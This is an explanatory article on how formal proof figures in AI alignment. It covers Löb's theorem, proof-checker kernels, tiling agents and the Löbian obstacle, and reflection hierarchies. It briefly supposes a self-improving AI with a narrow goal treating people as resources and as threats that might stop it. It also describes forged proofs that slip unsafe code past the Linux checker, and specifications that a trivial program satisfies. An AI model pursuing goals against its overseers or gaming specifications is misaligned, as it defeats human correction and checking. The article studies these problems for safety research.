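# Formal proof in AI alignment: as a model of how an agent reasons and as an outside check on what AI produces

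## Two uses of proof and the logic behind them

A formal proof is an argument detailed enough for a computer to check every step. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have used such proofs in two different ways.

A program that can rewrite itself might search for a proof that a new version of its code is safe, and switch to that version only if it finds one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a program that replaces its own code once it finds a suitable proof, and also agents that take only actions they can prove will satisfy some condition. An engineer could also use proof to check code written by an AI model, by asking the model for a proof that the code works and using the code only if a proof checker, a program that tests each step, accepts the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026)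 reports a mathematical version of this arrangement, in which an AI assistant helped write proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and the human researchers reviewed whether the formal statements matched their original results.

The self-rewriting program uses proof as its reasoning, finding proofs in order to decide what to do. The engineer uses proof as an outside check on something an AI made. The same logic governs both uses, but a theorem of that logic that Martin Löb published in 1955 is a direct obstacle for the self-rewriting program and barely affects the engineer. Explaining why requires some definitions.

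### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. A proof in a theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theory proves a sentence if some proof in the theory ends with it. From here on, T is a theory strong enough for arithmetic, such as PA.

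A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Kurt Gödel found a way to express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. Give every sentence and every proof a code number. The relation "p is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x" is then an ordinary arithmetical relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes as Proof(p, x). The sentence □P abbreviates "there is a number p that codes a proof of P in T". Since □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, T may be able to prove things about it. Three facts of this sort, the provability conditions, carry most of the weight in what follows:

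- If T proves P, then T proves □P. Given an actual proof, T can confirm by calculation that it is one.
- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). A proof of P → Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q.
- T proves □P → □□P. This is the reasoning behind the first condition, carried out inside T.

The third condition is laborious to prove in full, and textbooks tend to treat it briefly. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2021) describes a computer-checked version of the whole argument that runs to nearly 12,400 lines. About 4,600 of those lines are for Gödel's second theorem, whose proof relies on the third condition.

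Nothing in the list justifies the step from □P to P. The schema □P → P, with one instance for each sentence P, is called the reflection principle and expresses T's soundness within T. If T is sound, every instance is true, so one might expect T to prove them all.

If T is consistent, it does not prove every instance of the reflection principle, □P → P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, ¬□(0 = 1). This formula is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1), which is the reflection principle for the false sentence 0 = 1. So T cannot prove this instance, and Löb's theorem determines which others it can prove.

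### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it does by proving a much more general result, Löb's theorem, which states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. That is, T can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only when it can prove P itself.

Löb's paper ends with a version of the proof in everyday language. Take any sentence A, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is B itself. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A was. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* runs the argument with "I am Santa Claus" for A and provability in place of truth, and traces the absurdity to the seemingly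 harmless assumption that whatever is provable is true. Löb's theorem is a valid form of this argument, which works for exactly those sentences P for which T proves that if P is provable in T, then P is true.

Building B inside arithmetic requires Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to the claim that S has the property. Applying the lemma to the property "if this is provable, then P" gives a sentence ψ. Every line below is a theorem of T, given the assumption in line 1.

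1. □P → P. This is the assumption: T endorses reflection for P.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). The diagonal lemma supplies ψ.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)). Line 2 contains the left-to-right implication as a theorem, and by the first condition T proves that this theorem has a proof.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P). By the second condition, a proof of ψ would combine with the proof in line 3 into a proof of □ψ → P.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P). The second condition again, now on the right-hand side of line 4.
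6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is the third condition.
7. □ψ → □P. Lines 5 and 6 together: if ψ has a proof, so does P.
8. □ψ → P. Line 7 leads from □ψ to □P, and line 1 leads from □P to P.
9. ψ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 2, so the left-hand side follows.
10. □ψ. The first condition, on line 9.
11. P. Lines 8 and 10.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. Lines 2 to 7 hold for every sentence P, true or false, because they never infer P from the provability of P. Substituting 0 = 1 for P gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if T proves its own consistency, then T proves 0 = 1.

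Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If T is consistent, it cannot refute □(0 = 1), so adding □(0 = 1) to T as an axiom produces no contradiction, even though the axiom is false.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, as the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out. T's inability to prove its own consistency matters because it means T cannot prove the consistency of any stronger theory either. A weak, uncontroversial theory therefore cannot be used to show that a powerful theory containing it is consistent.

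Patrick LaVictoire explained why the theorem matters to AI research in a note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, published in 2015. According to the note's introduction, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. The derivation also never uses the fact that □ means provability, so the theorem holds for any notion of belief that satisfies the three conditions, provided the believer can form ψ.

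*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) raises this problem for the standard logics of knowledge and belief. S5, the textbook logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If a sentence like ψ is added, the agent knows everything, including contradictions. Defenders of S5 can reply that their logic contains no such sentence. Ahrenbach answers that many of these logics already include common knowledge, which is defined by a sentence that refers to itself: "P, and everybody knows this sentence." This answer is weak, because that self-reference is milder than ψ's and standard logics with common knowledge are consistent. The worry is better founded for an agent that reasons about arithmetic and its own code, because the diagonal lemma then guarantees a sentence like ψ, even if the designer doesn't want one.

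### Checkers, kernels and specifications

The engineer's proof checker belongs to a larger kind of software, the proof assistant, in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean includes a lot of code for finding and tidying up proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to trust this code, because a small, carefully written part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against the axioms and rules. The kernel rejects an invalid proof whether it comes from faulty automation, a language model or a person.

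This arrangement is useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a finite list of lines, and a checker tests each line against a short set of rules. Someone looking for a proof has, in general, no bound on how long it might have to be. A simple program can determine whether a given text is a proof in PA, but no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it.

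An example from operating systems shows the division of labour. Linux lets users load short programs into the core of the system, but only after a built-in analyser confirms that they are safe. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) discuss a program that writes two records into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first record takes up n bytes. The second starts at byte n and can take up at most 800 − n bytes, so it never runs past byte 800. But the analyser tracks the starting point and the length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the second record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects a safe program. A more precise analyser would be too slow and too large for the core of an operating system. Instead, a solver outside the core searches for a proof that an overrun is impossible, and a checker inside the core checks that proof. The proof has 33 steps and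 takes up 852 bytes, and its central line is n + (800 − n) = 800. Cai and colleagues proved that the checker's running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input.

The guarantee now depends on the checker being correct. The earlier checker for these Linux proofs had about 5,000 lines of code and no proof of its own correctness, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. At some steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking the reasoning, and they showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past the checker. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that a comparable bug in Lean's kernel would let someone produce a certified proof of a false statement. The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations. Users must still trust other things, including the C compiler, the formal account of machine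 arithmetic and the analyser that determines what needs proving.

Paulson rejects the common claim that Gödel's theorem forbids a proof checker from verifying itself, because it confuses two questions. The first is whether the checker's code faithfully implements its logic, and the incompleteness theorems don't prevent us from answering that, even in the same logic. The second is whether the logic is consistent, and here Gödel's limit does apply. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) locates the limit quite precisely for higher-order logic, the basis of several widely used proof assistants. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can prove this logic consistent as long as the copy under study has no axiom of infinity; a model with a single individual is enough. Once the copy has a suitable axiom of infinity, the proof needs a stronger theory, with a large universe of sets added. Coq, another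 proof assistant, organises its logic into a hierarchy of universes, and the same limit applies at every level. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) observes that one can hope to prove the version with n universes consistent only in a theory with n + 1. Confidence in the theory at the top must therefore come from something other than proof. Paulson says that for the usual axioms of set theory it comes from intuition and experience.

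A valid proof can still be a proof of the wrong thing. The theorem usually expresses a specification, a formal statement of what a program, plan or system must do or avoid, and the kernel cannot check whether that specification matches what its author meant. Avigad and colleagues point out that if a proof assistant's definition of multiplication is not really multiplication, a flawless proof that x times y equals y times x does not show that multiplication is commutative. Similarly, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which describes a hardware project in which no human reads any proof, reduces the reviewer's job to two questions: did the proof pass the kernel's check, and is the statement the intended one?

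### Proofs in hand and proofs promised

It may seem puzzling that Löb's theorem should trouble anyone, since mathematicians who work in PA accept its theorems every day even though PA does not prove □P → P in general.

An outside checker who examines a specific proof of a sentence P can accept P without a reflection principle. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, states that for any particular text t and any sentence P, Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves Proof(t, P) → P, which means that if t is a proof of P, then P holds. If t really is a proof of P, then PA proves P, and the implication follows. If t is not a proof of P, then PA can refute Proof(t, P) by calculation, because checking a proof is mechanical, and the implication holds trivially.

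Under the reflection principle □P → P, if any text t is a proof of P, then P holds. PA can prove this for each particular t, but it cannot in general combine these infinitely many proofs into one. Nogina shows that a small change to the schema for individual texts, from "if t is a proof of P, then P" to "if PA proves that t is a proof of P, then P", makes it as strong as the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

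A person or program that promises to accept whatever proofs arrive later needs the general principle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) uses it to define trust: one system trusts another about P if it proves "if the other system proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself about P only if it can already prove P. Delegation requires this kind of trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent handing decisions to a second agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the second agent might make, which is harder than approving a single judgement it can inspect. The self-rewriting program faces the same difficulty whenever its new version will also act on proofs. Research on tiling agents, which are agents whose successors keep their makers' safety properties, began with this problem.

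An engineer who installs a checker and lets through whatever it accepts also endorses an open-ended stream of future proofs, which requires believing that the checker's theory is sound. But the engineer holds that belief from outside the theory and may support it with a stronger theory or with long experience of the axioms. The self-rewriting program, if it has only T to reason with, would have to derive T's soundness within T.

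| | Proof as the agent's reasoning | Proof as an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches for the proof? | The agent | Anyone or anything: an AI model, a solver, a person |
| Who checks it? | The agent, in the course of its own reasoning | A trusted kernel outside the AI |
| What is the theorem about? | The results of the agent's own actions, including what its successors will go on to prove and do | A program, plan or modification that already exists and is open to inspection |
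| Whose soundness is assumed? | That of the agent's own theory T, which T cannot prove | That of the checker's theory, on the word of people outside it, who can appeal to a stronger theory as Benzmüller and Kirchner do |

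## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot trust its successor

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a proof searcher, axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, for instance by adding up future rewards. As Schmidhuber explains in a later overview, *2006* (2007), the searcher generates pairs of a proof and a program until a proof shows that a rewrite by the paired program will increase utility. The new code must be better than the old, and switching to it now must be better than continuing to search for another rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. A rewrite may change any part of the code and may even destroy the proof searcher. Nobody has built a full Gödel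 machine, and even one with unlimited computing power would have to pass over any improvement whose value it could not prove.

A new version that keeps the proof searcher will go on rewriting itself, so the old version must rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this difficulty in a simpler setting. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, considered Schmidhuber's criterion for switching programs underspecified, and the paper's model instead uses a simple condition on actions.

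### The parent, the successor and the Vingean principle

The model has a parent agent, a successor that the parent might build, and a goal expressed as a sentence G, such as "no disaster ever happens". The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. As in a proof assistant, an unreliable component can make the suggestions, because a simple verifier rejects any without a proof.

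The successor has the same goal as its parent and follows the same rule, using the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the name "tiling agents" from this repetition, which resembles tiles on a floor. This should be the easiest case. If the parent can't approve this successor, it is hard to see how it could approve a more ambitious one.

Let A(c) be the sentence "the successor takes action c". The successor's rule guarantees, for every action c, that

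A(c) → □(A(c) → G).

The parent can prove from the successor's code that if the successor takes c, then T proves that taking c leads to G.

The parent can't work out in advance which actions the successor will take. An agent usually builds a successor to get something more capable than itself, and an engineer who could predict every move of a chess program would play as well as the program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which requires the parent to trust the successor without predicting its particular actions. In the formal model, the parent's proof may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action c, if the successor takes c, then G". A proof that goes through the successor's actions one at a time violates the principle.

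The Vingean principle makes the parent depend on proofs it has not seen. If the successor had to submit a proof with each action, the parent could accept each conclusion without the reflection principle. But the parent would then be an outside checker and would have to be present for every decision, which is impossible for an agent that has overwritten its own code.

### The missing step

Suppose, for simplicity, that the successor will take a single action, and that this action alone determines whether G is achieved. The parent wants to prove that building the successor leads to G. The natural argument, for an arbitrary action c, is as follows.

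1. A(c) → □(A(c) → G). This is the successor's rule.
2. □(A(c) → G) → (A(c) → G). If T proves that taking c leads to G, then taking c does lead to G.
3. A(c) → G. If the successor takes c, line 1 supplies a proof that c leads to G, line 2 turns the existence of that proof into the fact, and G follows.
4. Since c was arbitrary, G holds whatever the successor does.

Line 2 is an instance of the reflection principle, □P → P, with A(c) → G in place of P. The parent reasons in T, so it needs T to prove line 2 for every c at once. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 for a particular c only if T also proves A(c) → G. In that case the parent could have shown that c was safe without mentioning the successor's proofs. An agent reasoning in T therefore cannot approve a successor on the grounds that it, too, will act only on proofs in T, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

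Adding line 2 to T as an axiom would not help if the successor's proofs could also use that axiom. Löb's theorem would apply to each action, so the enlarged theory would prove that every action open to the successor leads to G, including the catastrophic ones, and the successor's rule would allow them all.

The successor may have nothing wrong with it. A person who believes that T is sound can accept line 2 and conclude that the successor is safe. In an interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein asked why the AI shouldn't trust proofs in its own formal system, since its designers trust them and would otherwise have given it a different system. Löb's theorem prevents the AI from reaching that trust by its own reasoning.

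The successor can also be the agent's own later self. An agent deciding whether to leave itself running until tomorrow needs the same four lines.

### A program that must keep accepting chocolate

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) discusses a puzzle in which the same failure takes only a few lines to derive. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it is shown, as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. It should also accept a broad range of successors, because a program that rejects them all is safe but can never improve.

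*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) restates the puzzle in the logic of provability. It considers every finite chain of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, and calls X good if all the programs in all these chains accept chocolate. It follows that X is good exactly when it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. This condition can't itself be the definition of "good" because it would be circular.

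The natural program, which Payor calls Bot, always accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y as its successor exactly when T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, every program Bot accepts is good, so Bot is good too.

Now offer Bot an exact copy of itself. Bot accepts the copy only if T proves good(Bot), and that sentence unpacks as follows.

1. Bot accepts chocolate, so good(Bot) amounts to the claim that Bot accepts only good successors.
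2. Bot accepts Y exactly when □good(Y). The claim is therefore that □good(Y) → good(Y) holds for every program Y.
3. Let N be a program that refuses chocolate. T can easily refute good(N), so T treats good(N) as equivalent to a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.
4. For Y = N, the claim in line 2 becomes □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1), which is the statement that T is consistent.

If T proved good(Bot), it would also prove line 4, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, Bot turns down its own copy.

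N causes the trouble even though Bot would never accept a program that refuses chocolate. To approve its copy, Bot must prove that the copy would never accept N either. The copy would accept N if T contained a proof of a certain falsehood, and T cannot prove that it contains no such proof.

Bot accepts some successors. It accepts a program that takes chocolate and turns down every successor. It also accepts one that accepts only exact copies of itself, because T can prove by induction that each copy in the chain takes chocolate. But Bot refuses any program that, like Bot, considers any candidate and accepts it if T proves that it is good. A self-improving system would need successors of this kind, since nobody can list the useful new designs in advance. Payor then repairs Bot by changing what it has to prove.

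### Why a self-improving AI might need proofs

Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that the concern came from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI as good as people at AI research repeatedly makes itself better at it. Most goals would be dangerous in such a system. A computer whose only goal was to calculate more digits of π could treat people as a source of atoms for building more computers, and as a threat that might try to stop it. The first version therefore needs good goals, and those goals have to survive what might be billions of rewrites.

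Small risks add up over that many steps. If each of a billion rewrites had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the expected number of corruptions would be a thousand, and the chance of avoiding them all would be practically zero. According to Fallenstein, a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would be low enough for a 99% chance of avoiding any corruption. Testing can't establish a risk that low, because it would mean checking whether an early rewrite still has the intended results once the AI is vastly more capable, and nobody can run that experiment even once.

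When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, he argued that proofs accumulate risk differently. If the axioms are true, a billion proofs from them are no riskier than one, so the danger lies in the axioms and doesn't grow with each rewrite. Rewriting code also happens mostly inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside it. Fallenstein acknowledged that a cosmic ray can still disturb a transistor, so the AI would prove things about an ideal computer, then use error correction and ordinary probability to handle the ways the real one differs.

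This argument reserves proof for the code that checks whether an AI's future rewrites keep the same goals, because a mistake there may be permanent. Fallenstein did not expect an AI to use logic to reason about chairs, or to prove that its actions would lead to good outcomes in the real world. For image-processing code, where the AI can recover from a mistake, it might rely on experience of what tends to work. The Löbian obstacle arises in the goal-checking code because the AI must establish there whether its future judgements will be right.

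Muehlhauser asked why anyone should expect proof to work for a whole AI, given that formal verification scales badly and writing specifications takes people many hours. Fallenstein answered that people find it hard to turn their intuitions about why a program works into formal steps, but designers could build an AI whose intuitions were already close to formal proofs. This was speculation about an architecture that nobody had designed. Deep learning has since produced capable systems whose internal reasoning is nothing like formal proof.

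Yudkowsky wrote that the paper described something very far from a realistic AI, but defended it by comparing it to an explanation of how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such an explanation isn't enough to build Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, but he argued that someone who couldn't give it would be too confused about chess to build a practical program. The comparison supports studying simple models in general. It gives much less support to this one, because the rules of chess determine what a chess program has to do, while nothing comparable requires a self-improving AI to approve its successors by proof. A commenter on the announcement made a similar objection, arguing that there are so many possible models of a self-improving system, from a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions to the Chinese economy, that work on any one of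 them has little chance of being relevant. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model lets people say exactly what it fails to cover, but conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem brought anyone closer to building a safe AI.

### The dispute over ordinary confidence

In the comments on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013), Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, made the most detailed case that the obstacle was not important. People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without proving anything, and Steinhardt saw no reason why an AI should be different. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had assumed that a self-modifying agent must reason about its successor in formal logic, and pointed to a design in which the AI tests its successors in simulation.

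Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not face the Löbian obstacle, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence for billions of rewrites. People also modify themselves much less than they think. In the interview, Muehlhauser gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed his outlook but not his brain's basic learning algorithm. Simulation has the same limits as testing, since an early AI can't simulate a successor with far more computing power.

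Steinhardt had also proposed using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to bound the total chance of failure over a very long run by making failures tend to coincide. Yudkowsky wanted proof for a similar reason, to avoid adding an independent risk at every step. Fallenstein accepted that martingales allow a more flexible risk budget, but said that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence and that martingales do not provide it.

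A lot depends on the number of rewrites. With a hundred major redesigns instead of the billion Fallenstein assumed, a risk of one in ten thousand at each would give roughly the same 99% chance of success, and careful testing and informal argument might conceivably get the risk that low for some kinds of change. Fallenstein suggested that the real disagreement was over whether some form of reasoning could be informal enough to escape Löb's theorem and still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt agreed that it essentially was, but neither had an example to settle the question.

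Steinhardt's other proposal kept proof but tried to avoid the difficult logic by letting the AI adopt a modification only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. This would exclude some safe modifications that can't be proved safe, which Steinhardt considered a minor drawback. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this same idea. The proposal seems safe to a reader because the reader assumes that a modification with a proof of safety really is safe. The AI needs the same assumption when it considers a successor that follows the same policy, but it cannot prove that the assumption is true.

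Steinhardt answered that the AI should actually analyse the new code rather than rely on a general principle. Fallenstein responded with Yudkowsky's argument about long chains. Suppose each AI builds the next, up to the millionth. The millionth will use design principles that neither the programmers nor the first AI can understand, so no one at the start can analyse its code. They can only argue that it will be safe because its predecessor builds only safe AIs, and that the predecessor does so because of the one before it. The programmers need this argument to switch on the first AI, and the first AI meets the obstacle when it needs the same argument to build the second.

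The reply succeeds against detailed analysis, but it assumes that each AI must itself vouch for the whole chain of successors. Steinhardt's rule is much easier to apply if the proof checker stays outside the AI and no rewrite can change it. A proof about the next version then has to cover only what that version does between checks, not the soundness of later checks. The drawback is that the checker can't improve along with the AI.

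The same discussion included a comparison with program analysers like the one built into Linux. No tool can decide every question about every program, but analysers are still useful because they can leave some questions undecided. Steinhardt described one that either reports whether a program meets its specification or returns "unsure". Such a tool can even analyse its own code. An AI that got "unsure" for one modification could try another.

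JGWeissman, a commenter who had written an analyser of this kind for Microsoft's .NET software platform, explained why this doesn't remove the obstacle. The .NET analyser worked out which types of data could be in memory after each instruction and checked that the next instruction could handle them. Such an analyser looks for proofs of a form that a human programmer chose in advance, and it never has to assert that everything it proves is true. A program that searches for proofs of any form, and has to justify relying on them in future, does have to assert this. Trying another modification doesn't help it much either, because the Löbian obstacle excludes every successor that judges new candidates the way its parent does.

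Another example from the thread is a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The robot is then allowed to rewrite its own code, subject to the module's approval, and it proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. Refusing would be absurd, but an agent that follows the 2013 rule has to refuse, because the program with the faster routine will still act on proofs in T, and the agent can't prove that acting on them leads to G. The agent could easily prove that the two routines always produce the same output, but that proof wouldn't satisfy the rule.

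## Repairs that keep the agent reasoning by proof

The cake-baking robot could adopt its faster sorting routine if the new version reasoned in a weaker theory than the old one. Let T₀ be the original theory T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a version that reasons in Tₙ₊₁ from approving one that reasons in Tₙ, because no theory in the sequence proves its own soundness.

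### Theories that get weaker

Three generations are enough to show how the method works and how it ends.

1. The parent reasons in T₂ and considers a child that will act on proofs in T₁. To approve it, the parent has to get from "T₁ proves that action c leads to G" to "c leads to G". That step is an axiom of T₂, so the parent can build the child.
2. The child reasons in T₁. By the same argument, it can build a grandchild that acts on proofs in T₀.
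3. The grandchild reasons in T₀, which has no reflection axioms. It can still take ordinary actions that it proves will lead to G, but it can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀, including a copy of itself.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that starts in T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times, moving down one theory each time until it reaches T₀, which is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A designer could instead start the agent a billion theories above T₀, which would cover the billion rewrites that Fallenstein had in mind. But the agent would also use up a theory every time it decided to leave its code unchanged, because its later self counts as a successor. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that made it. Numbering the theories with infinite ordinals would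 avoid fixing the number of rewrites in advance, but the agent would still run out of theories, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

A Gödel machine has a further problem, because it must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it can't prove this for any rewrite. If its theory were inconsistent, a machine that carried on might later accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent.

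### Chains that never end

A chain of theories can't loop back to its start. If T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, then T₀ could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. But the chain can go on forever. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with showing that a computer can list an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. From here on the numbering runs the other way, so the agent using Tₙ builds a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁.

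The obvious way to build such a chain is to let each Tₙ be PA plus the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁. This definition is circular, since every theory depends on the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* describes a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that definitions of this kind still define a unique sequence. The theories in this sequence, however, are inconsistent. PA can prove, as a single statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, and Łełyk and Walsh's account of the earlier results includes a theorem that no sequence of consistent theories has this property.

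Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper avoids the problem by giving Tₙ the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. For any particular n, PA can check this condition by calculation, so each theory gets the reflection axioms it needs. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

These theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound. By Löb's theorem, each proves that the condition fails somewhere, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent. Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 workshop, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a better chain that Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found. Tₙ is now PA plus the axiom that if n is not the code of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

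The argument that this chain is consistent has two parts.

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. Then Tₙ proves nothing more than PA, Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
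2. Now suppose T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC could confirm this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The other theories must also be consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Each theory's extra axiom is therefore true, so all the theories are sound.

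Knowing that the successor's theory is consistent is enough for a goal such as "no disaster ever happens". Suppose the environment is computable and the successor's theory proves that no disaster will ever happen. If one happened at time t, the theory could also prove that it happened, by calculating events up to t, and so would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total rewards can be put in the same form, as long as the rewards are computable and later ones count for less and less. The successors' theories get weaker, but Fallenstein showed that their proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, stops falling after finitely many generations.

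This kind of trust can't be extended to every goal. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a computer can check the part after "such that". Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computer can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh have since found such sequences among lists that no computer can produce, for some ways of encoding the list in arithmetic. These sequences don't help an agent that has to write down its successor's theory.

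### Parametric polymorphism

The 2013 paper also includes an idea of Fallenstein's that lets every generation use the same theory. Add to T a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number, and the following axiom for every formula φ:

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

Unless κ is 0, anything T proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The box means provability in the whole theory, including these new axioms. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on data of any type. Here a proof has to work for any value of κ.

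The axioms hold whatever number κ is. If κ is 0, they require nothing, so they are true and so is everything T proves about κ. If κ is 1, they require T's theorems to be true when κ is 0, which they are. The same argument works for 2, 3 and every later number. Löb's theorem doesn't make T inconsistent. Substituting 0 = 1 for φ gives □(0 = 1) → κ = 0, so T proves that if κ is greater than 0, T is consistent. But T can't prove that κ is greater than 0, because all its theorems are true when κ is 0.

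An agent using this theory acts only if T proves that no disaster will happen in the next κ steps. Suppose the parent spends one step, which it can prove is safe, building a successor with the same rule.

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to cover.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof that no disaster will happen in the κ steps after it takes over. The axiom turns the existence of that proof into the fact that no disaster will happen in the first κ − 1 of those steps.
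3. The step spent on building and the κ − 1 steps that follow make κ steps, which is what the parent had to prove.

The successor can use the same argument to build its own successor, and no generation loses any axioms. But the goal is weaker, because the agent proves only that things will go well for κ steps, and as far as it can prove, κ might be 0. A person who sees that the theorems hold for every κ can conclude that no disaster will ever happen, but the agent can't. The rule also doesn't suit a goal that takes time to achieve. An agent that needs three steps to build a bridge can't prove that the bridge will be finished within κ steps, because κ might be 2.

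Losing a step lets the parent build a slightly stronger successor, one that reasons in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. If κ is 0, the parent doesn't need to prove anything, and if κ is greater than 0, T proves that the extra axiom is true.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too much can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a button eventually gets pressed. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

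The argument for waiting depends on trusting the later proof. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't prove that such proofs are right, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. They also note that a proposal by Christiano and colleagues to replace proofs with probabilities allowed almost the same mistake.

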